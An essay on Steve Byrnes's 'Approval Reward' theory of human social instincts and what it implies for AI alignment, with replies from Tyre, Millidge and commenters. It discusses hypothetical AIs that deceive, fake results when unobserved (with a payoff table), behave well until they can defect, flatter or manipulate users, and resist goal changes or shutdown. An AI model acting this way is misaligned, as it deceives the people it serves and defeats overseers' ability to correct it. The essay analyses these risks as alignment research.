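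An AI that kept these two parts separate could predict how each person would react to the news before they heard it. It would still have to find out how large each part was, because a total of 30 could be all r, all impact or a mixture. To do that, it would have to compare what people value across many situations or ask them why they value it. For example, Omar should care less about prestige in a profession where it doesn't lead to promotion, while Nora should care about it just as much. The comparison works only if people's values follow from their beliefs in a fairly rational way, as de Font-Reaulx assumes. Petra is a problem for this assumption because her desire for prestige came from its benefits but has continued without them. The formula can describe her only if prestige is assigned an intrinsic value, even though she learned to value it.

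Omar's mistaken belief also raises an ethical question. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help someone to smoke if the person wants to smoke only because he thinks it is harmless. Similarly, an AI might know before Omar does that prestige will never bring him the rewards he expects. Omar would choose job A today, but he would choose job B if he knew what the AI knows. Telling him would be better than overruling him or helping him to make the mistake.

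De Font-Reaulx's proposal can work whether or not approval is primary, but the AI would reach different conclusions in each case. If approval is primary, it has some intrinsic value for most people, so an explanation of why someone wants it can end with approval itself, just as an explanation of why she avoids burns can end with pain. The AI should then expect people to want approval even in circumstances nobody has experienced, such as a society where machines provide all the food, help and protection they need. If approval has value only because it brings such benefits, a person who grew up in that society might care very little what others thought of her.

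## What an approval reward would mean for building AI

An AI could work out what people value without wanting anyone's approval. Byrnes studies human social instincts largely to learn how an AI would behave with and without that desire. Many researchers who think it will be hard to give AIs acceptable goals expect powerful future AIs to be ruthless. Such an AI would do whatever best achieved its goals, and would deceive or harm people if that helped. Others find this prediction strange, because neither humans nor chatbots seem to behave that way most of the time.

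In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes says that he expects ruthless AIs too, but that anyone who expects them has to explain why humans mostly aren't ruthless. His explanation is Approval Reward. He thinks much of the disagreement over alignment comes from opposite assumptions, often unstated, about whether future AIs will have something like it.

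### Wanting to want

People have preferences about their own desires. For example, someone may want sweets but wish she didn't. To explain where such preferences come from, Byrnes considers how wanting something affects an agent. The obvious effect is that the agent acts on the desire and so gets more of what it wants. If an AI wants to cure cancer, that desire makes a cure more likely, so the desire is good by the AI's own standards. If an AI's preferences about its desires came only from this effect, it would approve of whatever it already wanted.

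A desire can also matter because something detects it directly, which is how Byrnes thinks Approval Reward works. A woman's friends can't read her mind, but her innate circuit responds when she imagines how they would see her. A desire they would admire therefore feels good to have, and one they would despise feels bad.

Reward functions in AI research almost never work this way. They usually depend on what the agent does or what happens around it, regardless of what it is thinking. Byrnes imagines someone secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. He thinks the robot would learn to want people to notice it following the rules, rather than to take pride in following them, and would be quite willing to deceive.

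### Six intuitions that may not apply to AI

Most people think it is normal for their goals to change, as long as the change seems like growth and not brainwashing. An AI that wants to cure cancer has a reason to resist any change to its goals until cancer is cured, because it would not finish the job if it stopped caring. Byrnes doubts that experience would make it more relaxed about such changes. Even if programmers had changed its reward function many times, it would always have some desires about the future that the next change would threaten.

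People also tend to feel that the desires they endorse have a different source from urges such as hunger. Byrnes thinks this is partly true, because urges mostly come from parts of the reward function other than Approval Reward. When people reflect, they can follow the desires they endorse over their urges and change how they live. An AI with something like Approval Reward might change even more, because it would probably have more ways to alter itself.

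An AI without an approval reward would mostly use reflection to pursue its existing desires more effectively. Two competing desires could coexist if each brought diminishing returns. Suppose the AI's satisfaction is ln x + ln y, where x and y are the hours it spends on two goals. With ten hours, an even split gives a satisfaction of about 3.2 and a nine-to-one split about 2.2, so by its present standards it has no reason to erase either desire.

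Helpfulness and deference seem natural too. If people hate how we are helping them, most of us think we should try something else. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano on this point and agrees that normal people think this way, but attributes it to Approval Reward. An AI without Approval Reward might treat objections as another obstacle. Many pessimists think it is unnatural for an agent with goals to be corrigible, which means letting people correct it or switch it off.

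Byrnes's most disputable claim is that people rarely take the first step of a long-term plan unless that step brings approval, real or imagined, almost at once. An 18-year-old who wants to be a doctor in 15 years might take a chemistry class now. If her brain discounted reward once a day, the discount factor γ would have to be about 0.99987 for a reward 15 years away to keep half its value. She has also never been a doctor, so she can't have learned from experience how rewarding it is. Byrnes thinks she studies because working towards medicine makes her proud now. He adds that people distrust plans without such a motive. When someone says he took a well-paid job to give the money to charity, many listeners assume he really wants the perks and the status.

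One reader objected that if Approval Reward can explain saving up for a car, it can explain almost anything, and couldn't tell how its predictions differ from a rival theory's. Another suggested that people enjoy making progress whether or not anyone would approve, which is close to Juechems and Summerfield's view that approaching a goal is itself rewarding. Byrnes agreed that other drives can support plans, as when a hungry person goes out to buy food despite feeling embarrassed about it. The student's patience is therefore weak evidence for Approval Reward, and an AI that enjoyed progress could be just as patient without caring what anyone thought.

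People also expect norms and institutions to survive a few cheats. Byrnes thinks they survive because about 99 per cent of people take pride in following norms and punishing those who break them. Suppose three officials vote on whether to prosecute a bribe. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being corrupt, most of the panel will be corrupt about three times in 10,000. If each has a 60 per cent chance, that rises to about 65 per cent of the time, slightly worse than leaving the decision to one official. Byrnes expects that no AI will follow norms for their own sake unless somebody designs it to. Copies of a single AI would also not be independent, so adding more of them to the panel might not help.

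The last intuition is that it is abnormal to treat other people as machinery to exploit. Byrnes thinks an AI without social rewards would treat people this way by default.

### Whether ruthlessness is the default

Several readers of *6 reasons* rejected its starting point. One argued that humans, who are deeply social, are our only example of human-level general intelligence, so Byrnes was treating a theory as the norm and the only evidence as an exception. This reader also doubted that an AI could understand people well enough to manipulate them without acquiring some empathy, because the two occur together in humans.

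Byrnes replied that humans, too, can understand people without feeling compassion for them. He puts sociopaths at about 1 per cent of the population, and other people can understand their enemies without feeling for them. Torturers know that their victims have feelings. If compassion can be missing in some people and reversed in most, it is probably separate from understanding. This shows that an AI could understand people without being kind, but not that it is likely to be unkind. Byrnes's argument for that depends on how the AI achieves difficult things. He argues that an AI that searches for whatever actions best achieve its goal will be ruthless unless something in its design prevents it, whereas one that imitates people will pick up some of their restraint.

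Perhaps an AI would learn to seek approval anyway, because it is a sensible policy for anyone who can't foresee every consequence. For example, a customer who tips a waiter she will never meet again may be keeping up a habit that usually benefits her. Byrnes answered that clever agents drop such habits when they stop being useful. He used to follow a rule to wear boots in the snow, but now that he understands the reason for it, he sometimes goes without them, which works better than always wearing them.

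Suppose an AI can save effort worth 3 by faking a result instead of doing the work. If people find out, it loses trust worth 10. Suppose also that an approval reward would subtract 4 by making the thought of faking unpleasant, even when nobody could find out. The last row shows a case where faking brings a much larger gain.

| Gain from faking | Chance of discovery | Net gain if approval is only a means | Net gain with an approval reward |
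|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 3 − 5 = −2 | −2 − 4 = −6 |
| 3 | 0% | 3 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| 30 | 0% | 30 | 30 − 4 = 26 |

Both AIs do the work when people are likely to catch them cheating, so watching them under those conditions would not show which one has the approval reward. When nobody can find out, only the AI with the approval reward stays honest, and even that AI cheats if the gain is large enough. An approval reward would have to be very strong, or grow with the stakes, to restrain an AI that could gain a great deal by cheating.

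The dispute about humans affects this argument. If Skinner is right that people learn to value approval only for what it brings, then many intelligent agents keep caring about it when it brings nothing, although Byrnes expects such agents to drop the habit. His comparison with boots is more convincing if approval is innately rewarding in people, because their honesty when nobody is watching then has a source that the AI lacks.

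Another reply was that companies will avoid building ruthless AIs because customers want reliable products. Byrnes thinks a sufficiently clever AI would behave well until it could get away with behaving badly. He compares it to a group planning a coup, which would be less dangerous if all its members had dementia. In that case, reliability would show that the AI was competent, but not that its goals were acceptable.

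### Tyre's argument from social status

Pessimists often cite evolution as a warning. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, yet people use contraception, so spreading their genes evidently didn't become their main goal. In *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, Eli Tyre argues that evolution did much better at making people pursue status. The signs of status differ between cultures, and many of them, such as a scientist's citation record, are recent inventions. People still recognise status and pursue it, sometimes through careers that take decades. Tyre takes it as good news that this goal survived a huge change in circumstances, since an AI's goals would have to do the same when the AI left training and entered the world.

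In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, dynomight accepts the objection that evolution was not selecting for status or other intermediate goals like it. Genes that help someone make attractive people laugh will not spread if that person never has children. A commenter on Tyre's post added that any agent shaped by selection will end up wanting something, and that an observer can then find a pattern in what it wants. Choosing the pattern beforehand is harder. An AI that became devoted to paperclips would look like a great success at instilling a love of paperclips, even though its makers did not want that.

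Tyre raised a related doubt in a footnote. He may have defined "status" after the fact to cover just those parts of the ancestral goal that people still pursue. One reader pointed out that grooming is a sign of status in some primates, but that learning this had not made the reader want more grooming. If human genes had been slightly different, people would want slightly different things and might call those "status". Culture may also have adapted to the drive, which would make it less surprising that the drive still works. Schools, armies and companies create ranks and titles partly because these motivate people.

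Defining status independently, for example as respect and voluntary deference, makes this doubt easier to test. By that definition, people sometimes fail to gain much status from what they do, as when they spend years on video-game characters or follow a famous singer's life from afar.

Byrnes questioned whether people have a single goal of status. In his example, Bob wants to sit at the popular table at lunch and dreams of being a film star at dinner. An observer can describe both as status-seeking, but Bob need not have any concept that connects them. His innate circuits may make each future attractive when he imagines it. Similarly, hunger could lead a caveman to plan for meat one day and vegetables the next even if he had no general concept of eating. Tyre replied that people steer towards prestige in such varied circumstances that an implicit concept of it seems likely. But a single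 circuit that made all these futures attractive could explain this behaviour equally well.

Tyre later called his post badly written and narrowed its claim. He no longer said that evolution had aligned humans, and he didn't claim that alignment is easy. Instead, he argued that evolution can at least sometimes turn an abstract concept into a long-term goal. In about 2020 he had believed that evolution could never have made people want to spread their genes, because it can attach desires only to things close to the senses, such as sweetness. Male sexual preferences fit that explanation, since a man who learns that an attractive woman is infertile doesn't usually find her less attractive. Status does not seem to fit, because people seek prestige on internet forums where they never see one another's faces.

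Byrnes thinks the senses are involved indirectly, because his proposed circuit learns from in-person meetings before it responds to online ones. The circuit also relies on the overlap between thinking "I am happy" and thinking "you are happy". He sees no comparable overlap for spreading one's genes, and nobody can observe the final result before they die. He concludes that this mechanism works for certain social goals but not for arbitrary concepts.

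If Byrnes is right, Tyre's narrower claim can still be true, but it is less useful to AI developers. They might be able to copy the mechanism to make an AI care how people feel about it, but they couldn't use it to make the AI care about whatever goal they chose.

### Copying the circuit or training on human text

The dispute between Byrnes and Millidge suggests two ways to build a considerate AI. If approval is an innate reward and researchers can work out its circuit, programmers could give a similar reward to a reinforcement-learning agent. If people learn most of their values from culture, training an AI on what people write may give it those values without any such circuit.

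Each approach depends on Byrnes's expectation that the most powerful AI systems will be reinforcement-learning agents that, like brains, keep learning as they act. These agents would have no Approval Reward unless programmers explicitly put it in. He doubts that large language models, which learn mostly by predicting human text, can become as powerful, because he thinks they get most of their abilities from imitating people and can't go far beyond what people already know. He admits he may be wrong, and new results could overturn his assumption.

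Millidge expects a system that first learns a world model from text, images and other data, probably with a language model at its centre, and then practises a wide range of tasks by reinforcement learning. Such a system would already contain concepts like honesty, and its rewards could depend on them. Tyre's argument doesn't require either design, but it assumes that evolution is similar enough to AI training that we can learn about one from the other.

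In 2023 Byrnes suggested that this difference explained why Millidge disliked his focus on innate circuits. He thought Millidge believed that larger language models, trained further on human ratings, would lead to AI with general human abilities. Byrnes said that if he believed that too, he would probably stop studying the hypothalamus and find something else to do. Millidge answered that their expectations might not be so different, since his design also involved a lot of reinforcement learning.

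Nobody yet knows how to copy the circuit, and an AI doesn't grow up in a human body, at human speed, among other people. Programmers would have some options that evolution didn't have, such as fixing the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend" so that the AI never enjoyed anyone's suffering. But Byrnes worries that leaving out a major emotion such as spite could disrupt the circuit's brief simulations of other people's feelings. The AI might need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

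An advantage of training on human text is that it already gives an AI something like the desire for approval. In *6 reasons*, Byrnes accepts that language models behave, at least to some extent, as if they had Approval Reward, because they imitate people who do. Pessimists reply that this behaviour is fake or fragile and will break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes doesn't take a side. Another reader warned that later reinforcement learning might not preserve the behaviour, since a model trained on human text has also learned to imitate sociopaths.

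A language model can imitate an honest person whether that person's honesty came from an innate reward or from culture. So evidence that approval is a primary reward would not show that training on text must fail, though it would help someone who wanted to copy the brain circuit that produces the reward.

Developers might also combine the approaches. Unlike genes, programmers can wait until a network has learned the concept of another person's opinion and then look for it. If they found it, they could make the AI's reward depend partly on whether it thought people would approve of its plans. This would resemble Approval Reward more than rewarding good behaviour does, but the AI might learn to think reassuring thoughts instead of making better plans.

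### What could go wrong with an approval reward

Approval can reward people for seeming helpful when they aren't. Byrnes blames the desire for approval for some of the ways people sugar-coat bad news, compete for credit and avoid blame. An AI with the same motive might flatter its users. A commenter argued that training chatbots on human ratings is already a pure form of approval reward, and that too much of it makes them sycophantic. Unlike Byrnes's proposal, this training rewards what the chatbot writes, regardless of what the chatbot thinks about its users' opinion. But either kind of reward could favour a pleasing answer over a true one.

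Manipulation is a more serious risk. Byrnes's circuit responds to how pleased someone seems, so an AI could get the reward by hiding its failures or by persuading people to like whatever it did. A reader pointed out that people have limited opportunities to cheat in this way, because others often catch frauds and nobody can edit their own mind. A powerful AI might be much better at deceiving people and might also be able to modify itself.

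An AI with an approval reward might not need real people to trigger it, because imagined approval is rewarding too. Much then depends on whose approval one imagines. One commenter reported replacing their imagined judge with a fictional character they chose, and then feeling proud of selfish acts for almost the first time. This is only an anecdote, but an AI could also find this loophole. Byrnes raises the possibility that people will become addicted to sycophantic digital friends, and an AI could likewise surround itself with simulated admirers.

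Even an AI that cared about real approval might not care about approval from humans. As another reader observed, people don't care whether birds approve of their lunch, and an AI could come to see humans the same way while valuing the opinion of other AIs. Byrnes notes that disapproval also doesn't hurt people when they regard the critic as unimportant or as an enemy, or when they don't pay attention. He thinks powerful people surround themselves with flatterers partly because approval feels good and they can choose their company, and a very powerful AI could do the same. Caring about the majority's approval is also risky, since many societies have approved of slavery.

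An AI with an approval reward would still have some reason to protect its goals. Byrnes points out that such a reward makes people want to impress someone in the future, as well as to feel proud now. An AI that wanted to impress someone in the future would have a reason to keep that desire and to prevent anyone from switching the AI off before it could do so.

Byrnes said he has strong concerns that Approval Reward would not work in a human-level AI, though he has no proof that it can't. He said he had not meant to suggest that it would definitely solve the problem. He wants to see a much more detailed design that lists everything programmers could adjust and considers how the reward might fail once the AI begins to modify itself or build successors.
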